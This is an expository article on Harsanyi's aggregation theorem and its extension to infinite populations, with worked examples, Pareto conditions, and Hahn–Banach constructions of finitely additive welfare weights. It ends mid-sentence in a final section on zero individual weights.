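# Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with infinitely many individuals

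## Harsanyi's theorem for a finite group

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem is a result in welfare economics about how a group can rank risky options when its members disagree. The economist John Harsanyi presented it in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Suppose that a group and each of its members rank risky options by expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. Then the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant. Harsanyi used this to argue for utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that maximises the sum of well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) point out in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that earlier utilitarians had mostly taken the summing for granted.

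The group can be a family, a country, a person torn between several moral theories, or alien species that agree to pursue common goals (Hänni 2023, *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem*). Harsanyi assumed that the group has finitely many members. In an infinite group, an integral may have to replace the sum, every individual may have weight zero, and sometimes no weights exist.

### Lotteries and utility

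A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. Suppose Ann is planning a holiday and likes the coast best, a city trip less and the mountains least. To measure where the city falls between the other two, we offer her a choice between the city for certain and a lottery that gives the coast with probability $p$ and the mountains with probability $1-p$. We then vary $p$ until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent at $p = 0.5$, and we assign the coast utility 1 and the mountains utility 0, then the city has utility 0.5.

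John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that such numbers exist for anyone whose preferences obey four axioms. The person can compare any two lotteries (completeness), and the comparisons never run in a circle (transitivity). Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the person prefers (independence). A lottery that ranks between two others is as good as some mixture of those two (continuity). For such a person there is a function $u$ on outcomes, called the person's individual utility, whose expected value is higher for one lottery than for another exactly when the person prefers the first. If a group's ranking of lotteries obeys the same axioms, the group has a social utility $W$ of the same kind.

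We write $u(x)$ for the expected utility of a lottery $x$. The whole theorem depends on the fact that the utility of a mixture of lotteries is the probability-weighted average of their utilities. For example, a fair coin toss between $x$ and $y$ has utility $\tfrac12 u(x) + \tfrac12 u(y)$.

The choice of 0 and 1 for Ann's scale was arbitrary. She would rank every lottery in the same way if the coast had utility 10, the city 0 and the mountains −10. In general, $u$ and $v$ represent the same ranking of lotteries exactly when $v = au + b$ for some positive $a$ and some $b$. Utility therefore has no natural unit or zero, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Ratios of differences in utility are the same on every scale. For Ann, the difference between the mountains and the city is always half the difference between the mountains and the coast. But the construction gives no way to compare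 Ann's differences in utility with anyone else's.

### The Pareto conditions

Pareto conditions require a group to respect the unanimous judgement of its members, and some are stronger than others. Four of them matter here, and the last column gives the weights that each one yields.

| Condition | Content | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | If everyone is indifferent between $x$ and $y$, so is society | Exist, with any sign |
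| Pareto preference | If everyone finds $x$ at least as good as $y$, so does society | Zero or positive |
| Strict Pareto | If everyone strictly prefers $x$ to $y$, so does society | Zero or positive, not all zero, provided that everyone strictly prefers some lottery to some other |
| Strong Pareto | If no one is worse off under $x$ than under $y$ and someone is better off, society strictly prefers $x$ | All positive, given Pareto indifference as well |

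Harsanyi's 1955 theorem uses the first row. Let $n$ people have utilities $u_1, \dots, u_n$ and let society have utility $W$. If Pareto indifference holds, there are real numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and $b$ such that, for every lottery $x$,

$$W(x) = a_1u_1(x) + \dots + a_nu_n(x) + b.$$

Pareto indifference alone does not determine the signs of the weights. For example, a malevolent planner who maximises $-(u_1 + \dots + u_n)$ satisfies it, because the planner is indifferent whenever everyone else is. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi suggested a stronger condition in a footnote to the same article.

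The table's results on signs come from De Meyer and Mongin (1995), *A note on affine aggregation*. Strict Pareto allows negative weights, even when combined with Pareto indifference. They give an example with a single quantity, of which society wants more, the first person wants less, and the second person does not care. No change makes both people strictly better off, so society satisfies Strict Pareto trivially. It also satisfies Pareto indifference, but the first person's weight is negative. The proviso in the table excludes such cases. Strong Pareto also excludes this one, because society would have to prefer a reduction in the quantity, which helps the first person and hurts nobody.

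Strong Pareto is also not enough by itself. Suppose two people have exactly opposed interests in one quantity, and society cares only about a second quantity, to which both are indifferent. Neither person can gain without the other losing, so Strong Pareto never applies, and society's utility is unrelated to theirs. The table therefore pairs Strong Pareto with Pareto indifference.

The names of these conditions vary in the literature. De Meyer and Mongin call the condition in the third row "Weak Pareto" and the one in the fourth "Strict Pareto". In *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, Pivato calls the one in the second "Semistrong Pareto".

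### Why the weights exist

The proof has three steps and uses gain profiles. The gain profile of a pair of lotteries $x$ and $y$ is the list of the individuals' utility differences, $(u_1(x) - u_1(y), \dots, u_n(x) - u_n(y))$. Society's gain is $W(x) - W(y)$.

First, society's gain depends only on the gain profile. Suppose that moving from $y$ to $x$ has the same gain profile as moving from $y'$ to $x'$. Person $i$'s expected utility is $\tfrac12u_i(x) + \tfrac12u_i(y')$ from a coin toss between $x$ and $y'$, and $\tfrac12u_i(x') + \tfrac12u_i(y)$ from a coin toss between $x'$ and $y$. These are equal because $u_i(x) - u_i(y) = u_i(x') - u_i(y')$. So everyone is indifferent between the two coin tosses, and by Pareto indifference society is too. Hence $W(x) + W(y') = W(x') + W(y)$, which rearranges to $W(x) - W(y) = W(x') - W(y')$.

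Second, the function $F$ from gain profiles to society's gain is linear. If we replace $x$ with a lottery that yields $x$ with probability $t$ and $y$ otherwise, every individual's gain over $y$ shrinks by the factor $t$, and so does society's. Swapping $x$ and $y$ reverses the sign of every individual's gain and of society's. If two pairs of lotteries have gain profiles $g$ and $h$, mixing the pairs with a fair coin produces the profile $\tfrac12(g + h)$ and the social gain $\tfrac12(F(g) + F(h))$. So $F$ respects addition and scaling.

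Third, a linear function of $n$ numbers is a weighted sum. Let $e_i$ be the profile in which person $i$ gains one unit and nobody else gains or loses anything. Any profile $g$ equals $g_1e_1 + \dots + g_ne_n$, so

$$F(g) = g_1F(e_1) + \dots + g_nF(e_n).$$

The weight $a_i$ is $F(e_i)$, society's gain when person $i$ alone gains one unit. If no pair of lotteries has the profile $e_i$, then $F$ is initially defined on only part of the $n$-dimensional space, but it always has a linear extension to the whole space, usually more than one. Holding $y$ fixed and collecting the terms that do not depend on $x$ into the constant $b$ gives the formula for $W$.

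When the profiles $e_i$ are available, the signs of the weights follow directly. If person $i$ gains and nobody else is affected, society's gain is at least zero under Pareto preference and above zero under Strong Pareto. Without these profiles, De Meyer and Mongin find suitable weights by separating two convex sets with a hyperplane, and they note that several of their arguments require finitely many dimensions.

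The main proof also depends on $n$ being finite, but only in its third step, because a profile with infinitely many non-zero entries is not a finite linear combination of the $e_i$. The coin tosses in the first two steps work for any number of people.

Harsanyi's own proof was less general. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) says it contains a mistake that led later writers to produce a variety of new proofs. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk instead say that Harsanyi relied on an assumption he did not state until 1992, roughly that any outcome for one person can be combined with any outcome for another. They think this assumption is harmless in ethics, where we can consider merely possible cases. The argument above does not need it.

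### Ann, Bob and three holidays

Suppose Ann shares her holiday with Bob, who likes the mountains best and the coast least. He considers the city as good as an 80% chance of the mountains and a 20% chance of the coast. They need a joint ranking, and they choose one that puts the coast first and the mountains last, and treats the city as being as good as an 80% chance of the coast and a 20% chance of the mountains.

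| | Coast | Mountains | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bob | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Household | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

The theorem guarantees that there are weights $a$ for Ann and $b$ for Bob, and a constant $c$. The holidays give the equations $a + c = 1$ for the coast, $b + c = 0$ for the mountains, and $0.5a + 0.8b + c = 0.8$ for the city. The only solution is $a = 2$, $b = 1$, $c = -1$, so the household maximises $2u_{\text{Ann}} + u_{\text{Bob}} - 1$.

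Changing only the household's utility for the city can make Bob's weight $b$ zero or negative. Ann is indifferent between the city and a coin toss between coast and mountains, because both are worth 0.5 to her. Bob prefers the city, by 0.8 to 0.5. The coin toss is worth 0.5 to the household. If the household also gives the city 0.5, the equations yield $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. Bob then does not count, which Pareto preference permits but Strong Pareto forbids. If the household gives the city only 0.4, then $a = \tfrac23$ and $b = -\tfrac13$. The household now prefers the coin toss, although Ann is indifferent and Bob prefers the city, and this violates Pareto preference.

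With these utilities, Pareto indifference places no restriction on the household's ranking, because no two different lotteries over the three holidays leave both Ann and Bob indifferent. It does restrict the ranking when there are more outcomes, or when people's utilities are more closely related.

### What the weights leave open

Ann counts for twice as much as Bob only on the scales in the table. If we measure her utility from 0 to 10 instead, her weight falls to 0.2, a fifth of Bob's, but the household still makes the same choices. If we measure it from 0 to 2, both weights are 1. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk make the general point that when the weights are positive, we can always choose scales on which every weight is 1, leaving a plain sum. To say that two people count equally, we need a way to compare their utilities, which the theorem does not provide.

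The economist Amartya Sen based an objection on this. A utilitarian gives everyone the same weight whatever their utilities turn out to be, whereas Harsanyi's weights are derived for one fixed list of utility functions and might be different for another list. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, accepted the criticism and proved a version in which the utility functions vary and the weights do not. d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, then obtained equal weights by adding an anonymity condition, under which swapping people's utility levels makes no difference. These versions require extra axioms, and they still leave utility distinct from well-being. If utility is, say, the square root of well-being, then total utility is higher when Ann and Bob each have five units of well-being than when one has ten and the other has none,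 although total well-being is the same.

The weights may also not be unique. Suppose that Bob values the city at 0.5 instead of 0.8. His utility is then one minus Ann's, so the two utility functions are linearly dependent (once constants are allowed). Both people are now indifferent between the city and the coin toss, so Pareto indifference requires the household to give the city 0.5. The household's utility is then the same as Ann's. But the weights 2 and 1 represent that ranking, as do 1 and 0, and 0 and −1. The same household can therefore be described as favouring Ann two to one, as ignoring Bob, or as ignoring Ann and working against Bob.

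A condition called independent prospects removes the ambiguity. It requires that for each person there be two lotteries such that only that person prefers one to the other. The original example meets this condition. Only Bob has a preference between the city and the coin toss, and only Ann has a preference between the city and a lottery with an 80% chance of the mountains and a 20% chance of the coast. Pivato notes that under this condition the weights are unique up to a common factor if the individual scales are held fixed.

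### Weights on groups of people

In a weighted sum, a group's weight is the total of its members' weights. With infinitely many people, one can also assign weights directly to groups. These weights are finitely additive if the combined weight of finitely many groups, no two of which share a member, is the sum of their separate weights. They are countably additive if this also holds for infinitely many such groups that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In a finite population, the two conditions are equivalent.

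Probabilities, which are weights with a total of 1, provide the standard example of the difference between finite and countable additivity. In a fair lottery over the whole numbers, every number has the same chance $p$ of being drawn. If $p$ were one in a thousand, any 1,001 numbers would together have a probability above 1. A similar contradiction follows for every positive $p$, so $p$ must be zero. Yet some number is certain to be drawn, so all the numbers together have probability 1. Countable additivity rules this lottery out, because infinitely many zeros add up to zero, but finite additivity allows it. The even numbers and the odd numbers can even have probability ½ each while every single number has probability zero.

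The mathematician Bruno de Finetti thought such a lottery legitimate. Easwaran, in *Why Countable Additivity?*, argues against it by comparing it with a lottery where you toss a fair coin until it lands heads, and the number of tosses is the winning number. The number $n$ then has probability $1/2^n$, so every ticket is more likely to win than in de Finetti's lottery, though each lottery has exactly one winner. Easwaran takes this to show that de Finetti's numbers are not probabilities. Weights on people need not be probabilities, but they share the oddity that one could raise every person's weight without changing the total.

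### Why anyone needs infinite populations

The most familiar infinite population is an endless sequence of generations. If society may go on for ever, it has infinitely many members. Economists who study fairness between generations often treat each one as an individual with its own utility function. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, call an endless sequence of generations the most obvious reason to drop the assumption of a finite population.

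A finite society can also be modelled as an infinite one. A planner who does not know what Ann wants may replace her with all the people she might be. Each of these "types" has its own utility function, and there may be infinitely many of them. Zhou (1997), who extends the theorem to infinite populations in *Harsanyi's utilitarianism theorems*, credits this idea to Harsanyi's work of 1967–68. Other economists use a continuum of people as a convenient model of a very large society. For that reason, *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024), for instance, spreads a population's preferences over the interval from 0 to 1 and applies Zhou's version of the theorem.

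The universe itself may also be infinite and contain infinitely many civilisations, most of them too far apart ever to affect one another. Some philosophers and decision theorists think that such civilisations could still cooperate through acausal trade. In acausal trade, agents who cannot interact each do part of what the others want, because each infers that the others exist, or probably exist, and will do the same for it if it does so for them. According to LessWrong's *acausal trade*, the agents need not resemble each other, share any goals, or have direct evidence of each other's existence.

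Such agents would need a common policy but cannot negotiate one. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) shows that a finite group of cooperators must all maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions to reach a Pareto-optimal outcome, one in which nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. In an infinite universe, that sum could have infinitely many terms.

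## From unanimous agreement to a linear rule

The coin-toss argument in the finite proof also works for an infinite sequence of generations. It yields a linear rule, which is a linear map $L$ from gain profiles to society's gain. For an infinite group, $L$ may not be a weighted sum, and representing it with weights of any kind takes further assumptions.

### Building the rule

Let the population have any size, and write $u(x)$ for the list of everyone's utilities under the lottery $x$. The gain profile of a move from $y$ to $x$ is $u(x) - u(y)$. We want to define $L$ on the span of these profiles, which consists of everything we can get from finitely many of them by scaling and adding.

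Each profile in the span is a positive multiple of a single gain profile. To see why, let $g$ be the gain profile of a move from $y$ to $x$, let $h$ be that of a move from $y'$ to $x'$, and take two positive numbers $\lambda$ and $\mu$. Mix $x$ with $x'$ in the proportion $\lambda : \mu$, and mix $y$ with $y'$ in the same proportion. The move from the second mixture to the first has the gain profile $(\lambda g + \mu h)/(\lambda + \mu)$, so $\lambda g + \mu h$ is $\lambda + \mu$ times a gain profile. If a coefficient is negative, we swap the two lotteries in that pair. We can therefore define, for every positive $\lambda$,

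$$L\big(\lambda\,(u(x) - u(y))\big) = \lambda\,\big(W(x) - W(y)\big).$$

The same profile can arise in many ways, and the definition makes sense only if they all give the same answer. The fair coin of the finite proof settles this for two moves with the same gain profile. For multiples of gain profiles we need a biased one. Suppose that moving from $y$ to $x$ gives everyone exactly three times as much as moving from $y'$ to $x'$. Society's gain had better be three times as large as well. Compare a lottery that yields $x$ with probability ¼ and $y'$ with probability ¾ with one that yields $y$ with probability ¼ and $x'$ with probability ¾. Everyone is indifferent between them, because a quarter of the large gain equals three quarters of the small one. By Pareto indifference society is indifferent too, so

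$$\tfrac14\big(W(x) - W(y)\big) = \tfrac34\big(W(x') - W(y')\big),$$

which is what we needed. In general, if $\lambda(u(x) - u(y)) = \mu(u(x') - u(y'))$, we use the probabilities $\lambda/(\lambda+\mu)$ and $\mu/(\lambda+\mu)$ instead of ¼ and ¾.

$L$ is linear because $W$, like each individual utility, gives a mixture of lotteries the weighted average of their utilities. If we set everyone's utility to zero at some reference lottery, then $W(x) = L(u(x)) + b$, where $b$ is society's utility for that lottery. Conversely, any $W$ of this form satisfies Pareto indifference, since two lotteries that give each person the same utility must have the same $W$. This equivalence is the first of Zhou's two theorems on general societies. The second is that $L$ is non-negative exactly when Pareto preference holds.

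The argument uses lotteries only because we can average them. De Meyer and Mongin isolated the property it needs, which they call convex range. It requires that for any two options and any proportion, a third option has the corresponding average utility for every individual and for society. Given convex range, Pareto indifference holds for $n$ people exactly when society's utility function is a weighted sum of theirs plus a constant. The earlier results on the signs of the weights also follow.

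The functions could also be the probabilities that several experts and a committee assign to events. If every event with positive probability can be split into two events that each have positive probability, a theorem by Aleksei Lyapunov guarantees convex range. A committee that finds two events equally likely whenever all the experts do must then combine the experts' probabilities linearly. Lyapunov's theorem covers only finitely many experts. For an infinite panel, McCarthy and colleagues restore convexity by adding coins of every possible bias, so that the panel also compares events such as "it rains and this coin lands heads".

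They also give a shorter proof that $L$ exists. They pair each gain profile with society's gain and take the span of these pairs. Pareto indifference means that a zero profile is never paired with a non-zero social gain. Subtracting one pair from another then shows that no profile is paired with two different social gains. So the span is the graph of a function, and the function is linear because its graph is a linear space. The proof also shows that $W$ determines $L$ on the span of the gain profiles.

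### Why the rule need not be a sum

Suppose we know how much society gains when each person alone receives a one-unit benefit. With finitely many people, this determines the social value of every other change, but with infinitely many, it determines only the value of changes that affect finitely many people.

Suppose a fund serves an endless sequence of generations. It can do nothing, give one unit of utility to a single generation, or give one unit to every generation. It can also choose any lottery over finitely many of these options.

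| Option | Who gains | Social utility |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Nobody | 0 |
| Help generation $n$ | Generation $n$, by one unit | $1/2^n$ |
| Help everyone | Every generation, by one unit | 3 |

The benefits to single generations are worth ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, which add up to 1, but helping everyone is worth 3. These values are consistent because adding finitely many benefits to single generations never produces "everyone gains one unit". This society considers helping the first generation as good as a one-in-six chance of helping everyone, whereas a society that used the sum would consider it as good as an even chance.

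For any two of the fund's lotteries, all sufficiently late generations have the same gain. If we call that common gain $g_\infty$, the linear rule is

$$L(g) = \tfrac12 g_1 + \tfrac14 g_2 + \tfrac18 g_3 + \dots + 2g_\infty.$$

$L(g)$ is positive whenever nobody loses and somebody gains, so even Strong Pareto does not force the rule to be a sum. We also cannot repair the sum by choosing other weights, because the second row of the table already fixes each generation's weight.

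A weaker kind of additivity still holds when we divide the population into finitely many groups. For each group, we take the profile in which its members have their actual gains and everyone else has zero. These partial profiles add up to the original one, so their values add up to its value, provided that $L$ is defined on all of them. For example, a unit for each of the first ten generations is worth $1 - 1/1024$, and a unit for each of the later ones is worth $2 + 1/1024$, which makes 3 in total. However many early generations we remove, the rest are still worth more than 2 as a group, although each generation counts for less than the one before.

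Within a finite group the rule is still a weighted sum, and rescaling utilities can again make it an unweighted one. If we divide generation $n$'s utility by $2^n$, every generation has weight 1, and the social value of any change that affects finitely many generations is the sum of their gains. McCarthy and colleagues prove that such scales exist whenever Strong Pareto and Pareto indifference hold and people can compare all lotteries, and they say that the rule then "extends summation". The rule is simply a sum if, for each lottery, only finitely many people have any chance of existing, and a person who is certain not to exist always has utility zero.

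### From the rule to weights

To find the weight of the odd-numbered generations in the fund example, we need to apply $L$ to the profile in which they each gain one unit and the even-numbered ones gain nothing. But no combination of the fund's options produces that profile, so $L$ is not yet defined there, and we must first extend it beyond the span.

Linear extensions always exist, but an arbitrary one may assign a negative value to a profile in which everybody gains. We want to keep $L$ non-negative, meaning that it never assigns a negative value to a profile without losses. Pareto preference guarantees this on the span. A profile in the span with no losses is a positive multiple of a gain profile $u(x) - u(y)$ with no losses, so everyone finds $x$ at least as good as $y$, and society does too. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Aggregation for general populations without continuity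 or completeness*, point out that this does not in general make $L$ non-negative on profiles that never occur.

Two further assumptions are enough to extend the rule to all bounded profiles, those in which no gain or loss exceeds some fixed size. First, a common bound limits everyone's utility. Second, there is a common improvement, a change that raises everyone's utility by at least some fixed positive amount. The second assumption is stronger than requiring a change that benefits everyone. If generation $n$ gains $1/n$, everyone is better off, but the gains shrink towards zero, so no fixed positive amount is below all of them.

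Each person's unit of utility is arbitrary, so we can try to satisfy these assumptions by changing units. If each person's utility is bounded, we can always satisfy the first by measuring everyone from 0 to 1. But this may violate the second, because a fixed gain becomes tiny for somebody whose original scale was very long. Regardless of units, the two assumptions together require that some single change raise each person's utility by at least a fixed fraction (say, 1%) of its full range.

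*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* assumes only that everyone strictly prefers one particular lottery to another. But its individuals are the points of the interval from 0 to 1, and utility varies continuously across them. Each individual's gain from the preferred lottery is therefore a continuous positive function on that interval and has a positive minimum, so the unanimous preference is automatically a common improvement.

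The extension is an application of the Hahn–Banach theorem, in its form for non-negative maps. Let $v$ be a bounded profile outside the span. To keep $L$ non-negative, its value at $v$ must be at least $L(y)$ for every $y$ in the span that gives nobody more than $v$ does, and at most $L(z)$ for every $z$ in the span that gives nobody less. So we need a number $r$ with

$$\sup_{y \le v} L(y) \;\le\; r \;\le\; \inf_{z \ge v} L(z).$$

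Such a number exists. There are profiles on both sides of $v$, since large positive multiples of the common improvement lie above it and large negative multiples lie below it. Whenever $y \le v \le z$, the difference $z - y$ contains no losses, so $L(y) \le L(z)$, and therefore the lower limit cannot exceed the upper one.

Now set $L(v) = r$ and extend $L$ linearly to the profiles $y + tv$. If $y + tv$ contains no losses and $t$ is positive, then $v \ge -y/t$. The choice of $r$ gives $r \ge -L(y)/t$, so $L(y) + tr \ge 0$. For negative $t$, the same argument uses the upper limit on $r$. The extended $L$ is therefore still non-negative on profiles without losses, and we can add more profiles in the same way. There are usually too many to list one after another, so the standard proof uses Zorn's lemma, a consequence of the axiom of choice, to show that an extension to all bounded profiles exists.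 The proof does not show how to find one.

Without a common improvement, the span may contain no profile above $v$, and for some rules no non-negative extension exists. The assumption that profiles are bounded usually can't be dropped either. In the fund example, suppose generation $n$ gains $n$ units. For every whole number $k$, this profile gives every generation at least as much as the bounded profile in which generation $n$ gains the smaller of $n$ and $k$ units. That bounded profile is worth more than $2k$, so the unbounded one would have to be worth more than every number.

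Once $L$ covers all bounded profiles, the weights are easy to read off. For any group $A$, let $\mathbf{1}_A$ be the profile in which each member of $A$ gains one unit and nobody else gains or loses, and define the group's weight as

$$m(A) = L(\mathbf{1}_A).$$

These weights are never negative. They are finitely additive because, if $A$ and $B$ have no member in common, the profile for the combined group is $\mathbf{1}_A + \mathbf{1}_B$. The set $I$ of all individuals has finite weight $m(I)$, which is positive unless society is indifferent between all lotteries. If it is positive, dividing the weights by $m(I)$ gives a finitely additive probability measure.

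It remains to recover the value of an arbitrary profile from the weights of groups. If a profile contains only finitely many different gains, $c_1, \dots, c_k$, and $A_j$ is the group that gains $c_j$, then linearity gives $L(g) = c_1m(A_1) + \dots + c_km(A_k)$. For any other bounded profile, round every gain down to the nearest hundredth. The rounded profile has finitely many different gains, and nobody's gain has changed by more than 0.01, so society's gain has changed by at most $0.01\,m(I)$. Finer rounding makes the error as small as we like. The limit is by definition the integral of $g$ with respect to $m$, so

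$$W(x) = \int_I u_i(x)\,dm(i) + b.$$

This is the infinite counterpart of Harsanyi's weighted sum. In the fund example, generation $n$ has weight $1/2^n$, so the weights of the individual generations sum to 1, but the whole population has weight 3. The remaining weight of 2 belongs to no single generation. The assumptions so far do not require the weights to be countably additive. Zhou obtains an ordinary integral only under extra regularity conditions.

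A real planner might respect Pareto indifference only roughly. Nascimento (2025) proved in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* that, with finitely many people, society's utility is then still close to a weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant. If society's utility never differs by more than $\epsilon$ between two lotteries that leave everyone indifferent, some such sum is within $\epsilon/2$ of it for every lottery. The proof relies on having finitely many individuals, and Nascimento only conjectures an extension to Zhou's setting.

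For Pareto indifference and a general linear rule, the usual Hahn–Banach theorem is enough. Society's utility is a linear function of the difference between two lotteries, and it is never larger than $\epsilon$ on differences that leave everyone indifferent. The theorem takes the function restricted to those differences and extends it to all differences between lotteries with the same bound. Subtracting this extension from society's utility leaves a function that is zero whenever everyone is indifferent, so it comes from a linear rule. Adding a suitable constant reduces the error to $\epsilon/2$. This argument does not control the sign of the rule.

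### How many profiles must occur

McCarthy and colleagues require neither a common bound nor a common improvement. They prove two main theorems, which differ in whether society keeps its original utility function.

In Theorem 6, Pareto indifference holds exactly when some linear rule, applied to the individual utilities, represents society's ranking. If Pareto preference also holds, the rule can be non-negative on all conceivable profiles. If Strong Pareto holds too, the rule can be strictly positive, so that it assigns a positive value to every profile in which somebody gains and nobody loses. The theorem also covers people who cannot compare some lotteries. For them it adds a fourth condition, that if one person cannot compare $x$ with $y$, society must not rank $x$ at least as high as $y$, even if everyone else does. Because the theorem is so general, the social utility that the rule produces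 may have vectors as values instead of real numbers.

Theorem 7 expresses the original $W$ as $L(u) + b$, which is always possible under Pareto indifference. But to make $L$ non-negative or strictly positive on all conceivable profiles, the theorem requires domain richness, which means that the gain profiles that occur span the whole space. Since every profile in the span is a multiple of a single gain profile, every conceivable profile of gains and losses must then occur, up to scale, between some pair of lotteries. $L$ therefore doesn't have to be extended to any other profiles, so Pareto preference directly makes it non-negative everywhere, and $L$ and $b$ are unique.

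For a finite population, domain richness is equivalent to independent prospects, the condition that each person has a preference between some two lotteries that everyone else is indifferent between. For an infinite population it is much stronger, and McCarthy and colleagues call it "perhaps surprisingly strong". The fund can help each generation separately, so independent prospects holds, but it cannot help all the odd-numbered generations and no others, so domain richness fails. Domain richness also fails whenever a common bound limits everyone's utility, because the profile with gains 1, 2, 3 and so on is not a multiple of any bounded profile.

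Domain richness is so strong that it makes most of the population irrelevant. Suppose we can number the people 1, 2, 3, …, society's utility is a real number, and $L$ is non-negative on every conceivable profile. If infinitely many people had positive weights $a_1, a_2, \dots$, consider the profile in which the first of them gains $1/a_1$, the second $1/a_2$, and so on. Each would contribute 1 to society's gain, so the total would exceed every real number. So only finitely many people can have positive weight.

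The rule also has no leftover weight of the kind we saw in the fund example. Remove the people with positive weight, and let $w$ be any profile without losses for the others. Form a new profile by multiplying person $n$'s gain by $n$. For every $k$, the new profile gives at least $k$ times as much as $w$ to everyone except the people numbered below $k$, who have no weight. The new profile's value is therefore at least $k$ times that of $w$ for every $k$, which is possible only if $w$ has value zero. So a condition meant to give every conceivable profile a value leads to a rule under which only finitely many people count.

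Zhou asked whether the theorem about Pareto preference holds without domain richness, and showed that it does under further assumptions. McCarthy and colleagues give counterexamples showing that domain richness cannot be dropped in general. They instead define $L$ only on the span, where it is non-negative without any richness condition. This is enough to describe society's choices, but it does not assign a weight to every group, which is why constructing the weights required the bound and the common improvement.

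### Undecided people and finite menus

An infinite population is much easier to handle when there are finitely many outcomes. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) reached this result from another direction in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, by asking what happens to Harsanyi's theorem when people are undecided between some lotteries. They represent such a person by a set of utility functions, and the person finds $x$ at least as good as $y$ only if all the functions in the set agree. Society may be undecided too, in which case it also has a set of utility functions.

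For finitely many people, Pareto preference implies that every social utility function is a non-negative weighted sum of individual utility functions, one from each person's set, plus a constant. This requires a technical condition, discussed below. Pareto indifference alone can lead to odd results, as in the paper's example with four outcomes.

| | $w$ | $x$ | $y$ | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
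| Second person, function $a$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second person, function $b$ | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Society | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Society's utility is the first person's, plus twice $a$, minus $b$, so the second person counts both positively and negatively. No single weight would work, because matching society's values for $w$, $y$ and $z$ would require giving both people weight 1, and then $x$ could be worth at most 2. Danan and colleagues call such a rule bi-utilitarian.

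Their extension to infinitely many people treats the population as one undecided person, whose set of utility functions contains everyone's utility functions and all averages of finitely many of them. This person finds $x$ at least as good as $y$ exactly when everyone in the population does. Applying the theorem to this one-person society gives social utility functions that are finite weighted sums of individual utility functions, however many people there are.

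The sums can be finite because there are finitely many outcomes. With three holidays to choose from, a utility function is a list of three numbers, and we can make the first one zero by adding a constant. If two people's utility functions are linearly independent after this adjustment, everyone else's is a weighted sum of those two plus a constant. Under Pareto indifference, so is society's, even if there are infinitely many other people.

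The signs are less cooperative. Suppose that person $n$, for $n = 1, 2, 3$ and so on, assigns the coast utility 1, the mountains 0 and the city $1/n$. Society assigns the coast 1 and both the mountains and the city 0. Its utility for each lottery is the limit of the individual utilities, so society never contradicts a unanimous weak preference, and Pareto preference holds. We can write society's utility as

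$$W = 2u_2 - u_1,$$

which gives $2 - 1 = 1$ for the coast and $2 \cdot \tfrac12 - 1 = 0$ for the city. But no non-negative sum will work. Everybody finds the city slightly better than the mountains, so any sum with a positive weight in it would rank the city above the mountains too.

The technical condition of Danan and colleagues excludes this case. It requires the set of non-negative weighted sums, with constants added, to be closed, meaning that it contains the limits of its members. Here the individual utilities converge to society's, which is outside the set. Non-negative, finitely additive weights still exist, because moving from the mountains to the coast is a common improvement. They give the whole population weight 1. Each person's weight must be zero, because the city is worth no more to society than the mountains, although person $n$ prefers the city by $1/n$.

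### Many weights for one ranking

The society in the last example can therefore be described in two very different ways. One description gives weight to only two people, with a negative weight on the first. The other has no negative weights and gives weight only to infinite groups. Both yield the same expected utility for every lottery, so we couldn't distinguish them by any choice among the three holidays. In the finite case, Ann and Bob's household had several descriptions because their utilities were dependent on each other. An infinite population adds another source of ambiguity, because the weights of infinite groups may be undetermined even when we know every individual's weight.

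In the fund example, this happens with the odd-numbered generations. The profile that gives each of them one unit lies above the profiles that help only the first few of them, and the values of those profiles approach $\tfrac12 + \tfrac18 + \tfrac1{32} + \dots = \tfrac23$. It lies below the profiles that help the first few odd-numbered generations and then everybody after them, and the values of these approach $\tfrac23 + 2 = \tfrac83$. The Hahn–Banach argument allows any value from $\tfrac23$ to $\tfrac83$. If we choose $\tfrac53$, the even-numbered generations have weight $\tfrac43$. If we choose $\tfrac83$, they have only $\tfrac13$, and the odd-numbered generations have all the weight that belongs to no single generation.

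Whichever number we choose, society ranks the fund's lotteries the same way, because every comparison between two of them depends on a profile in the span, where all the extensions agree. In general, the choices determine a group's weight exactly when the lower and upper limits in the Hahn–Banach argument coincide for that group's profile, as they do for a finite group of generations.

We could settle the question if the fund could also help only the odd-numbered generations. We would then ask what chance of helping everyone society considers just as good as that option. If the answer were five in nine, the weight would be $\tfrac53$. Until such an option exists, saying that "society cares more about the odd-numbered generations" describes the extension we picked and has no consequence for what society does.

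This ambiguity does not affect what society chooses, even if society evaluates each lottery by the worst extension, because all extensions of one linear rule give an available lottery the same value. Nascimento (2011), in *Zhou's aggregation theorems with multiple welfare weights*, extends Zhou's theorems to a society with several sets of weights, which can give the same available lottery different values. That society evaluates each lottery by the weights that give it the lowest value, so these differences affect what it chooses, and it may prefer to randomise.

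## Weights that give every individual zero

In the earlier holiday example, person $i$ gives the coast utility 1, the city $1/i$ and the mountains 0, while society gives the coast 1 and the other two 0. The example satisfies Pareto preference, and therefore Pareto indifference, but no finite sum of individual utilities with non-negative weights represents society's preferences.

An infinite sum does no better. Because the city is worth nothing to society, non-negative weights $w_i$ would have to satisfy

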